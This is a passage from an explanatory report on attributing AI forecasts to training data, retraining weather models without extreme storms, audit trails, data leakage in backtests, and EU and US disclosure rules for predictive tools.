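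Calculating test loss requires knowing the outcome, but the same formula works with the forecast in place of the test loss. In the water example, the model's only parameter is the average, 120. With half the squared error as the training loss, the gradient for the marathon day is 120 − 200 = −80, and the Hessian is 1. The forecast equals the parameter, so its gradient is also 1. The estimated change in the forecast from removing the marathon day is (1/5) × 1 × 1 × (−80) = −16, while the true change is −20.

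| Sales on the removed Saturday | Forecast without it | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 122.5 | +2.5 | +2 |
| 100 (either one) | 125 | +5 | +4 |
| 90 | 127.5 | +7.5 | +6 |
| 200 | 100 | −20 | −16 |

The estimates are too small because the first-order formula extrapolates from the effect of reducing a case's weight very slightly, as if every further reduction had the same effect. With five cases, each estimate is four fifths of the true change. With thousands of cases, the gap would be too small to notice.

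The errors are more serious for neural networks. The derivation assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters, but developers often stop training early, and a network may have many good sets. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse. It also has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for GenCast, which has about 57 million parameters, the full Hessian would contain more than 3,000 trillion numbers. Researchers therefore use approximations and need a way to check their accuracy.

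### Testing attributions against retraining

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test for attribution methods that has become standard. Researchers pick many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record each model's output for one test case. The attribution method gives every training case a score, and the sum of the scores in a subset is the method's prediction for the model trained on that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 means its predictions were unrelated to the results.

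TRAK needed to train only a handful of models, compared with thousands for the best methods at the time. It approximates the neural network with a simpler model, for which the influence of each training example is easy to calculate, and compresses the gradients to save memory. On one image task and one language task, it could match the best methods with 100 to 1,000 times less computing.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, came much closer to the results of retraining. Their method goes back through the training run step by step and adds up how much each case's weight affected the final output. This gives the exact influence function without approximating the Hessian. When they removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language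 model, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate when they removed up to 20% of the data, because even an exact influence function is a first-order estimate.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. MAGIC needs three to five times as much as training the model once, and it has to repeat the work for every output. FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, takes about seven days to train on four graphics processors. At the same ratio, attributing one of its forecasts would take three to five weeks, by which time the predicted weather would have passed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses the related problem of attributing many outputs at once with limited computing.

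### Random variation between training runs

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because developers start from random parameter values and feed in the cases in random order. Suppose an oat milk forecast falls from 55 cartons to 53 after the developer retrains the model without the data from last year's promotions. Removing that data may have caused the drop, but retraining on the full data might also have given 53.

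MAGIC keeps the starting values and the order of the training data fixed, so it shows how one specific model would have differed without a given case. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how removing a case would change the whole range of models that training might produce.

Comparing the spread of forecasts across training runs with and without a case can reveal influence that an average would hide. Suppose five runs on the full data give forecasts of 53, 54, 55, 56 and 57, and five runs without a certain case give 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65. The average is 55 both times, so a method that compares only averages would rate the case as irrelevant. Yet without it, the forecast depends much more on chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they fitted curves to a small set of points. Removing one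 point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs.

An attribution can refer to one model or to the average of many, and the two may differ. A planner checking a forecast usually needs the attribution for the specific model that produced it. A developer deciding what data to use next time will care more about the range across models.

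### How far better retrieval can go

In *FrED*, Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate more closely how training data influences a model's output, without access to the model's internals. Their method combines numerical similarity with a knowledge graph, a network of recorded facts about each case. They first tested it on an image generator trained on paintings, with a graph of facts such as each work's style and who had taught the artist. They checked the results against models retrained on random halves of the data.

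Comparing images pixel by pixel achieved a linear datamodeling score of less than 3, where 100 is perfect, for generated images in two styles. A stronger measure of similarity scored 8.8, FrED scored 21.3, and the best method with access to the model's internals scored 32.3. Extra facts about each case clearly helped, but similarity alone was a very poor guide to the influence of training data.

Aivalis and colleagues couldn't run this test on weather forecasts because they found retraining global models too expensive, so their flood study covers only the search for similar past floods. They took 24-hour forecasts by Huawei's Pangu-Weather for 237 floods between 2018 and 2022 and looked for the ten closest matches to each. With the knowledge graph, an average of 65.7% of the matches were in the same country as the forecast flood, compared with 50.9% without it.

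That improvement is not very surprising, since the graph described the land cover and the species seen within 10 kilometres of each flood. It also doesn't show what shaped the forecasts. *FrED* explicitly says that the matches are not evidence that the floods influenced the forecasts, or even that the floods were in Pangu-Weather's training data. A forecaster could use such a list to find floods in comparable places, but has no reason to think the model learned from them.

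### Retraining a weather model without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They retrained FourCastNet on five versions of ERA5 for 1979 to 2015, using low air pressure at sea level as the sign of a strong cyclone.

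| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every global snapshot with pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, chosen at random from snapshots without strong cyclones |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Snapshots with such low pressure in the tropical Western Pacific |
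| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Snapshots with such low pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

The pressure limit roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 and above. For each training set, Sun and colleagues trained five models from different random starting values to separate the effect of the data from chance. They had to train all 25 from scratch, because any existing model would already have learned from strong cyclones. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

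The difference was clearest for Hurricane Lee in 2023. Almost all of the 255 forecasts fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5, when the models were trained on the full dataset or on one with data removed at random. When the training data excluded strong cyclones, every forecast stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. Those models predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in their output suggested that anything was wrong.

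The same happened across all 20 storms. If the forecast started while the storm was weak, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would strengthen for about a day, after which the strengthening slowed sharply near the maximum intensity in their training data. If the storm was strong at the start, they predicted that it would weaken. A smaller training set can't explain this, because the models trained with data removed at random did about as well as those trained on the full set.

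The models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones, and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms. Ordinary tests would have missed their failure, which appeared only in forecasts of the strength of very strong storms.

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many mid-latitude winter storms with equally low pressure, but this similarity didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Those winter storms get their energy mainly from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones are driven by heat released from condensing water vapour, so winds and pressures develop differently in the two types of storm.

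Training on storms from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong Pacific cyclones still forecast strengthening in every Pacific storm tested, and for 3 of 13 they did about as well as models trained on the full data. A search for past cases with similar pressure could have returned winter storms that didn't help the forecast, and a search limited to the same ocean would have missed the most useful cases.

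The experiment is good evidence about a group of training cases, but it can't show which storm shaped the forecast for Lee. It also covers only one model and one kind of weather, although Sun and colleagues expect other models that learn in the same way to have the same weakness.

### Records outside the training range

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested existing AI models, without training new ones, on weather more extreme than anything in their training data for the same place and calendar month. It compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Compared with ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, the land areas studied had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave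 can produce thousands.

Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES forecast record-breaking weather better than every AI model at almost all forecast lengths. The results for 2018 were similar. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts for each place were loosely capped.

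Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that Google DeepMind had fine-tuned on operational analyses from 2016 to 2021. Those years include the test year, and this data leakage should have given the model an advantage. It still did worse than HRES on the records.

This looks very much like the failure that Sun and colleagues found, but without retraining, another cause remains possible. All the AI models in the test give a single forecast, and training a model to minimise its average error favours middle values over extremes. GraphCast's developers used squared error. If temperatures of 36 and 42 degrees are equally likely, the best forecast by that measure is 39. Pangu-Weather's developers used absolute error, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues note, which makes the median the best forecast. The median stays below any heat record that has less than an even chance of being broken.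 A model can therefore forecast too few records even if it has learned that they are possible.

### Results from newer models

Zhang and colleagues did not test probabilistic models, which produce an ensemble of forecasts instead of one. They expected these models to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather because the models learn from the same history. In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues reported that this expectation was wrong, at least for heat. They compared GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022, again measured against 1979 to 2017.

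Depending on the forecast length, between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN and 11% to 21% for GenCast. The two AI models also gave better probabilities for a record than the physics-based ensemble did, at every forecast length and in every region.

The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are judged against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022, but only about half of them were also records in the operational analyses. Judged against ERA5, FGN and GenCast lost most of their advantage over the physics-based ensemble, which was better on some measures. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better, although about half of the station records were higher than every member of their ensembles had forecast.

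I think these findings are compatible with the cyclone experiment.

A heat record applies to one place and one month, and the training data for a global model usually includes hotter days from somewhere else. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones everywhere from their models' training data, and the models lost skill. They recovered much of it when the training data included strong cyclones from another ocean. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on forecasting beyond the training data. Those results also cover only one year and one variable.

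The newer models are better at forecasting a cyclone's position than its strength. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's location than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds over the first several days. Both models had learned from strong cyclones, so this failure is different from the one in the retraining experiment.

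Only removing past extremes from the training data and retraining would show how much the newer models depend on them. Wessel and colleagues propose more experiments of this kind, and Sun and colleagues call for them on other types of extreme weather. A developer could, for example, withhold the European heatwave of 2003 from every stage of training and publish the model's forecasts for it. Forecasters know such events well, so they could easily judge the result.

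*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a test of whether StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms, can produce storms more extreme than those in its training data. The researchers withheld the most severe storms from training, then gave the model the initial rainfall of each one and had it generate 32 versions of what might follow. Many were longer and more intense than any storm in the training data. But because the researchers had also set the model to produce an extreme storm, the test doesn't show that StormGen would have predicted one from the initial rainfall alone.

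### What users can find out for themselves

Most users have neither the model's parameters nor its training data, so they can't run TRAK or MAGIC, let alone retrain the model. They can still ask the supplier which datasets the model learned from, which years those datasets cover, and whether anyone later fine-tuned the model and on what data. For a model like NOAA's, the answer should include the data used to train GraphCast as well as NOAA's own data.

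Because ERA5 is public, weather forecasters can look up whether a forecast temperature would break the record for that place and month during the training years. If it would, they can check whether similar weather has occurred elsewhere in the world, and whether the model gives a single forecast or an ensemble. A single forecast just below a record is more suspect, because AI models that give only one forecast tend to understate extremes.

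A demand planner can often see the retailer's sales history, even without access to the model. If the retailer trained the model on that history, the planner can count how many past days had a similar price, promotion and season. Two such days are little evidence for a forecast, and if there are none, the model is extrapolating. A general-purpose model such as Chronos-2 was trained on other organisations' data, so the same check shows only what the model could have received as input.

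Users can usually find out when a language model's training data ends, but not which texts shaped an answer. If a user asks the model which texts led it to forecast a 7% probability, it will generate a plausible reply, but it has no record to base it on.

Some tools show "similar past cases" beside a forecast. These can help a user judge what might happen next, but users shouldn't treat them as the reason the model produced its number unless the supplier has retrained the model without them and found that the forecast changes.

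## Records and access that make an independent audit possible

Users have to take much of what a supplier tells them about a forecast on trust. An independent auditor, such as a regulator or a university researcher, can check these claims, but needs records made at the time and some access to the tool. Those records, called the audit trail, should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct a forecast months later, from the input data to the number people acted on.

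### What an audit trail must hold

The table below shows a full record for the oat milk forecast of 31 cartons. The forecast was low because the software had entered zero sales for a day when the till was offline. A lineage record would supply the first two rows.

| Item | Oat milk example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 14 | The auditor tests a newer model and misses a fault in the old one |
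| Input snapshot | Sales table at 11:40 p.m. on Wednesday, with Tuesday at zero | A rerun uses the corrected sales and gives a forecast in the fifties |
| Random seed or ensemble members | The number that started the random draws | A rerun gives a different forecast, and nobody can tell whether chance explains it |
| Post-processing | Rounding to whole cartons | The model's raw output doesn't match the screen |
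| System forecast | 31 | Nobody can work out what the override changed |
| Issue time | 11:55 p.m. on Wednesday | The forecast might have appeared after the shop opened |
| Override, author and reason | 50, by the planner: "Tuesday's zero is a till fault" | Good judgment looks the same as a lucky guess |
| Outcome | 50 sold, shelf empty from 6 p.m. | Nobody can calculate the error |

A note that the shelf was empty matters as much to an auditor as the sales figure. If a planner changes the forecast to 50 cartons and the shop sells all 50, the override looks perfect without that note, although customers might have bought 60 if the shop had stocked them.

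The version number recorded for a forecast has to cover every program used to produce it. In WeatherNext Cyclones, the Google DeepMind model that hurricane forecasters used in 2025, a neural network produces maps, and a separate program called the tracker turns them into a storm's position, wind speed and size. On 25 September 2025, in the middle of the hurricane season, DeepMind replaced the tracker but left the network unchanged. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, by Alet, Andersson and colleagues, reports that the new tracker noticeably improved the wind speed forecasts. It greatly improved the storm size forecasts, because the old tracker had accidentally smoothed them. A log that gave only the network's version would show a single model all season. Alet and colleagues therefore evaluate the old tracker, the new one, and the sequence of the two that forecasters actually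 received.

An auditor of the same model needs its random seeds, because the model feeds random numbers into its network to make each ensemble member different. For the standard ensemble, the system runs 16 forecasts from each of four saved sets of parameters, then keeps 50 of the 64, taking 13 from each of the first two sets and 12 from each of the other two. An auditor who has the seeds and the selection rule can try to regenerate those 50 forecasts, rather than only checking that the published ones look like something the model might produce. Different chips may still round numbers differently, so the auditor and the developer should agree beforehand how closely a rerun must match.

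Issue times are easy to get wrong in weather forecasting, because centres label a forecast by the time of its starting data. Two forecasts labelled 00:00 may reach users hours apart. Hurricane forecasters need a forecast within six and a half hours of the labelled time. ECMWF's ensemble arrives too late for that, so they typically use a run that is 12 hours old. When Alet and colleagues compared the ensemble with their own model, they assumed a delay of only 6 hours, which favoured ECMWF. Someone with only the labels could not have worked out how large that advantage was.

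### Three levels of access

Good records are of limited use to outsiders who can't see them or can't run the model. Anyone who has a model's weights (the parameters that training produced) and the accompanying code can make new forecasts.

| Access | What an outsider can test | What the outsider still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Archived forecasts and outcomes | Error, bias, skill and calibration, overall or for one kind of case | How the forecast would change with different inputs |
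| Weights as well | Whether a rerun matches the archive, and how the model responds to altered or missing inputs | Which past cases shaped the forecast |
| Weights and training data | Whether test cases were also training cases, and what changes after retraining without certain cases | Why a person overrode the forecast, unless somebody wrote it down |

Auditors can check a good deal from archived forecasts alone. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) offers files with the error of each official Atlantic forecast from 1970 to 2025, and of each East Pacific forecast from 1989. The largest are about 6 megabytes, so anyone with a laptop can recalculate the agency's averages or select the storms relevant to one stretch of coast. However, the files leave out the system forecasts that the specialists saw, so on their own they can't show whether a specialist who departed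 from a model was right to do so.

*Accelerating Community-Wide Evaluation of AI Models for Global Weather Prediction* (Radford, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a free public archive of AI weather reforecasts, which are forecasts made for past dates with a finished model. The archive covers GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer version of FourCastNet, with forecasts twice a day for ten days ahead. Most of it goes back to October 2020. The team made each reforecast twice, once from the American weather service's starting data and once from ECMWF's, so users can see how much the starting data mattered for a particular storm without running the model themselves. Running GraphCast takes a graphics processor with 35 gigabytes of memory, which many forecasting offices don't have.

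### The WeatherNext release

The scientists who reviewed WeatherNext Cyclones for *Nature* received only part of its code and disagreed about whether outsiders needed more, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). One referee found the partial code sufficient because a reader could combine it with the public GraphCast code to train and run a version of the model. Another ran the demonstration without trouble but objected that the architecture and weights were missing, and that both were important for reproducibility. The first referee's standard would let other scientists build a similar model, but an auditor who wants to know why WeatherNext Cyclones made a particular forecast needs that model's weights.

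Google DeepMind published the code and weights of its WeatherNext models on 6 August 2026. The release covers WeatherNext Cyclones, a later update called WeatherNext 2, and a small version that runs in a free online notebook, according to *WeatherNext* (2026). Google licenses the code under Apache 2.0 and all other materials under Creative Commons BY 4.0. Both licences let anyone use and change the material, even commercially, provided they keep the required notices and credit the source.

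An auditor is much better off with the downloaded copy of the model, because Google forbids customers who use its cloud service to reverse engineer the model or use the forecasts to develop a competing product.

The release includes sample data, but users have to assemble the full training set themselves. Alet and colleagues report that they trained the network first on ERA5 data from 1 January 1979 to 15 January 2018. Later stages added IBTrACS, an international archive of storm tracks and strengths, and finally ECMWF's operational analyses. Outsiders can obtain much of this data. The instructions for the team's earlier models, Google DeepMind's *GraphCast and GenCast*, direct users to public copies of ERA5 and the operational analyses, though separate terms may apply to the data.

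An auditor can't rebuild the training set exactly from the names of the datasets alone. Alet and colleagues created an extra wind variable by fitting a formula that converts four other agencies' wind speeds to the American definition. They also replaced missing sea temperatures over land with the lowest sea temperature in part of the data. An auditor who retrained the model without these steps would be testing a slightly different model.

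Computing power also limits independent audits. A single 15-day forecast takes about a minute on one of Google's specialised chips, and the 50-member ensemble uses 64 chips at once. The small version needs only one chip, but Alet and colleagues stress that it doesn't reflect the skill of the full model, so an auditor who found a fault in it would still have to check the full model for the same fault.

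Google now recommends its most recent model, WeatherNext 3, for new projects, but the release doesn't include it. Google's list of open models ends at WeatherNext 2. Outsiders can therefore examine the workings of the model that forecasters relied on in 2025, but they can judge WeatherNext 3 only by its forecasts.

### Data leakage

Every accuracy figure in an audit depends on a fair test. Data leakage, which is usually accidental, occurs when information about the outcome reaches the model in training or testing and makes the model look more accurate than it is.

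Suppose a developer has 1,000 days of oat milk sales and picks 200 at random as a test set. For ten days in March, a rival's closure raised sales. About eight of those days will fall in the training data, so a model that uses the date as an input can learn that sales were high in the middle of March and forecast the other two days well. That accuracy doesn't help a planner, because when the next closure begins, the model will have no sales data from the days that follow.

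The standard remedy is to train the model on earlier days and test it on later ones. A gap between the two periods also helps, because weather and shopping habits carry over from one day to the next. Radford and colleagues applied this rule to their archive. The fine-tuning data for the operational version of GraphCast end in 2021, so its reforecasts start in January 2022.

An auditor should also ask which data the developer used to choose the model's settings. Pangu-Weather's developers trained the model on data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on 2018, but chose its settings using data from 2019, the year after the test. This probably matters little for forecasts a few days ahead, since little of the atmosphere's state persists for a year. It could matter a lot for sales forecasts, since a product that becomes popular in one year usually stays popular into the next.

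Input data can also give a test forecast the benefit of hindsight. ERA5 combines observations in 12-hour windows, from 21:00 to 09:00 and from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC, so its estimate of the atmosphere at midnight uses readings from as late as 09:00. A test forecast that starts from this estimate has a small advantage that no live forecast could have. ECMWF's operational analyses use only readings that were taken within three hours of the stated time and had arrived when the centre needed them. Storm records raise the same problem. When Alet and colleagues tested their model on past storms, the tracker started from positions in IBTrACS, which don't exist yet while a storm is under way. The live system has to use the estimates forecasters have at the time.

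### Forecasts made before the outcome

A forecast archived before the event can't contain the outcome, whatever data the model learned from. DeepMind began publishing live forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones on 12 June 2025. One of the *Nature* referees had evaluated them independently and described live forecasting as significantly harder than the usual tests. The model still gave better probabilities for storm strength and rapid intensification than existing models. This is stronger evidence than a score on past storms, because the referee didn't have to rely on the developers to keep the test data separate from the training data.

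Users of an archive need to know which of its forecasts were live. Google offers WeatherNext 2 forecasts from 2022 onwards, but the model went into operation only in October 2025, so the earlier ones must be reforecasts. These are useful for studying the model's behaviour, but they aren't evidence of what it would have forecast at the time.

A supplier's archive may also be short-lived. In its *Model deprecation* notice, Google withdrew support on 29 July 2026 for the Earth Engine and BigQuery datasets of two older WeatherNext models and told users to move to newer ones. Anyone who may need to investigate a forecast later should keep their own copy of it.

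A company that doesn't want competitors to see its forecasts can still prove when it made them by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the outcome is known, the company gives the auditor the file, and the auditor checks that it produces the same code. The company should do this for every model it is considering. If it secretly tests ten useless models, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one will look good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

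An outside body can score AI forecasts in live comparisons. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* bases its claim of greatest accuracy on live evaluations by Brightband, an outside organisation. In October 2025, more than 200 experts met at a workshop in Canada on how to evaluate AI weather models. A group called the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project then drew up a plan for a larger comparison, which would test AI and physics-based models on one shared global dataset. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), from the UN's weather agency, the WMO, the tests will cover extremes, tropical cyclones and physical consistency, as well as regions that global studies often neglect, including Africa and South Asia. The group planned to publish results from June 2026.

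The plan aims to prevent overlap between training and test data for both kinds of model. Another problem raised at the workshop is that developers often train an AI model to do well on the same score that evaluators later use to judge it, which can distort the forecasts. Some scores reward forecasts that are too smooth, and others lead models to predict too much rain. A model can therefore rank first on data it has never seen and still produce unrealistic weather. Evaluators can spot this more easily if they use several scores, including some that the developers didn't use in training.

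### Backtesting language models

Backtesting a forecasting tool means asking it about past events and comparing its answers with what happened. The developer of a weather model can list every year in the training data and test the model on a later one. A language model learns from a very large collection of text, and its developer may state only the month when that text ends. If the training text includes the outcome of a test event, the backtest measures the model's recall rather than its forecasting skill.

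Memorizing even a small share of the answers can raise a model's score considerably. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about 2025. Its training data included the answers to 20 of them, and it gets all 20 right. It gets 60% of the other 80 right, which adds 48 correct answers. Its score is 68%, but a user who asks about the future should expect 60%.

A model's training data can reveal an outcome without stating it directly. If the question is whether a company would go bankrupt by May, an article from September that mentions its new factory reveals the answer. A stated end date for the training data doesn't rule this out, because developers may add newer text when they train the model further.

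Search tools are a second source of leakage. A tester can restrict the tool to pages from before a certain date, but website owners edit old pages without changing the date shown, and an old article may appear beside today's headlines. The safe method is to give the model copies of pages saved before that date. This is the same requirement as the input snapshot in the audit trail.

Questions written after the events can hint at their answers. Someone who writes questions in December about the previous March will tend to remember events that made the news. Few people would think to ask whether a particular bridge would close that month unless it had closed, or nearly had, so a model can guess that it closed without knowing anything about the bridge. Testers can avoid this problem by using questions written before the events.

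A tester can partly check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on questions resolved before and after its training text ends. Suppose the model gets 82% of the earlier questions right and 64% of the later ones. The later questions may have been harder, so the tester also checks how scores changed for human forecasters who answered all the same questions before the outcomes were known. If their score fell from 70% to 66%, harder questions explain about 4 points of the model's 18-point drop. The other 14 points suggest leakage, although with a few hundred questions, chance could account for several of them.

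Live tournaments avoid these problems because nobody knows the answers when the bots and people submit their forecasts. The near tie between professional forecasters and bots in summer 2026 comes from such a tournament, so it is much better evidence than a high score on old questions. But a tournament tests a whole system, not just the language model inside it. Most winning entrants combine several forecasts, so an auditor who knows the model's name but not the rule for combining its answers can't reconstruct their entries.

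Live testing is slow. Auditors can't score a forecast about the end of the year until then, and by that time the developer may have replaced the model. They would have to wait 14 years to score a forecast on Alexander's question about the rate of colds in 2040.

### What European law will require

Few suppliers will keep and share all these records unless a customer or a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed duties. They apply to systems the law classes as high-risk, including many tools for scoring job applicants or students, but would not normally cover a shop's sales forecast.

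Article 10 covers data governance. Developers must document where their training, validation and test data came from and how they prepared them, and must look for gaps and possible biases. Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the developer must be able to show to the authorities. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 13 requires instructions that tell the organisation using the system what it is for, how accurate it is and what its known limits are. (The duty to provide for human oversight is in Article 14.)

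None of these duties applies yet. The main start date was to be 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties for high-risk uses such as employment and education start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety rules start on 2 August 2028. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the official reason for the delay: the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The amendment also simplifies the paperwork for smaller companies.

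Even when the articles apply, they will not guarantee that an auditor can reconstruct a forecast. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A developer could probably comply without saving the full input data for each forecast. The Act also lets companies delete logs after six months in some cases, which is long enough to check a forecast of next month's staff turnover but too short to check a prediction about whether a student will finish a three-year degree.

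### The end of a US disclosure rule

The United States already had a narrower rule in force. From January 2025, federally certified health record software had to show users certain facts about any predictive tool it supplied, such as a sepsis warning system. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 of these "source attributes". They included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

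In December 2025 ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, proposed to drop these requirements. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026, and the removal takes effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed abolishing 34 of the 60 certification criteria but abolished only 14. The rule still removes all the source attributes and the risk management duty, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

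ONC mainly argued that users did not read the information. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that developers had told the office that most clinical users did not engage with it. The law firm Reed Smith noted that ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage.

That claim is plausible, because a doctor responding to a sepsis alert has no time to read 31 facts about the software. But the evidence comes from the companies that had to write the documents, and it concerns only one group of readers. The people most likely to need the training data's dates and patient groups are those who choose the tool for the hospital or investigate it after repeated false alarms. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Most shoppers don't read those labels, but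 people with allergies and the officials who test food do.

### Cost and secrecy

Cost is a stronger objection. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the US health department expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion. The share that comes from the source attributes may be small. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the work of checking AI tools would now fall on them. If they are right, part of the saving only shifts costs to them, possibly at greater total expense, since a developer can describe its training data once while hundreds of hospitals would each have to ask. ONC expects developers to invest the money they save rather than lower their prices.

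Full audit trails cost more than labels, mainly because of storage. Each reforecast in Radford and colleagues' archive takes up 7 to 9 gigabytes. A retailer's input data are far smaller, and a company can keep one dated copy of a table that thousands of forecasts share. It can also limit full records to overridden forecasts and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because auditors can't find the errors that planners failed to notice by looking only at overridden forecasts.

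A company whose training data contain patients' records or a client's sales has good reason to keep the data from the public. An auditor can still examine them under a confidentiality agreement, and the dates and sources of the data usually reveal little about any one patient or client. The WeatherNext release shows that a leading company can publish the weights of a model that professionals have relied on, at least once it has a newer one. Many of the benefits of disclosure do not require the weights. For example, an archive of dated forecasts and outcomes exposes poor calibration without revealing how the model works.

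The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support rules unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Until then, a hospital that wants to know what data a tool was trained on will have to negotiate for that disclosure in its contract, and a small rural hospital has less bargaining power than a national chain.

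## Checking a forecast before acting on it

An audit can take months, but a planner has to order stock tonight, and a hurricane specialist has to write a new forecast every six hours. Neither can wait for the outcome, so they need other ways to judge whether a forecast is sound. Most users can run at least some of these six checks:

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
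| Compare with an independent model | A fault in one model | A fault that both models share |
| Compare with the previous run | A sudden fault in the input data, or a situation in which small changes matter a lot | A forecast that is wrong every time |
| Look at the ensemble spread | A situation with several likely outcomes | An error in every member |
| Compare with domain knowledge | Impossible or very unlikely values | A believable number that is wrong |
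| Look up the record in similar cases | A fault that keeps recurring | A new fault, or one too rare to show in the record |
| Compare the inputs with the training range | A forecast that extrapolates | Errors in ordinary conditions |

The forecast of 31 cartons of oat milk was too low because of a false zero in the sales table. Comparing it with a second model's forecast might not reveal the error, because a model that used the same table might forecast 33. Checking the inputs against the training range might not reveal it either, because shops close on some holidays and the training data may contain many days with zero sales. But if Monday night's run had forecast 54 cartons for the same Thursday, and neither the price nor the promotions had changed since, the drop to 31 would be a good reason to look at the inputs. So would the planner's knowledge that the shop has lately sold at least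 40 cartons a day.

### When models agree

Agreement between two models is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two weather models are each right about heavy rain on 80% of days. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of days (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). When they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94% of the time. If the second model is a copy of the first, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time.

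Most AI weather models fall between these extremes because they share much of their training data. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes an international comparison that includes six AI models from national and European weather centres. Five of the six were trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, and three of those five are based on GraphCast's design. In most of the AI models, temperatures in the middle of the atmosphere drift colder during the forecast. The exception is the model from Germany's weather service, DWD, which was trained on a different dataset. The drift may come from temperature differences between ERA5 and the analyses used for fine-tuning. One exception is weak evidence for this, especially as DWD also used a different training method, but the drift does show that several models can share an error.

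Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, measured how much error ten AI weather models share. They ran the models from 30 starting dates and split the errors in a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns into a shared part and a part specific to each model. The shared part made up about 50% of the error variance after one day and 62% after eight. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the shared part would have been about 10%.

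The errors of any two of these models had an average correlation of about 0.6 after a week. A standard formula shows what this means for someone who consults *n* equally accurate models whose errors all have the same correlation *r* with one another:

equivalent number of independent models = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For ten models and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent models is 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Averaging all ten reduces the error no more than averaging two independent models would.

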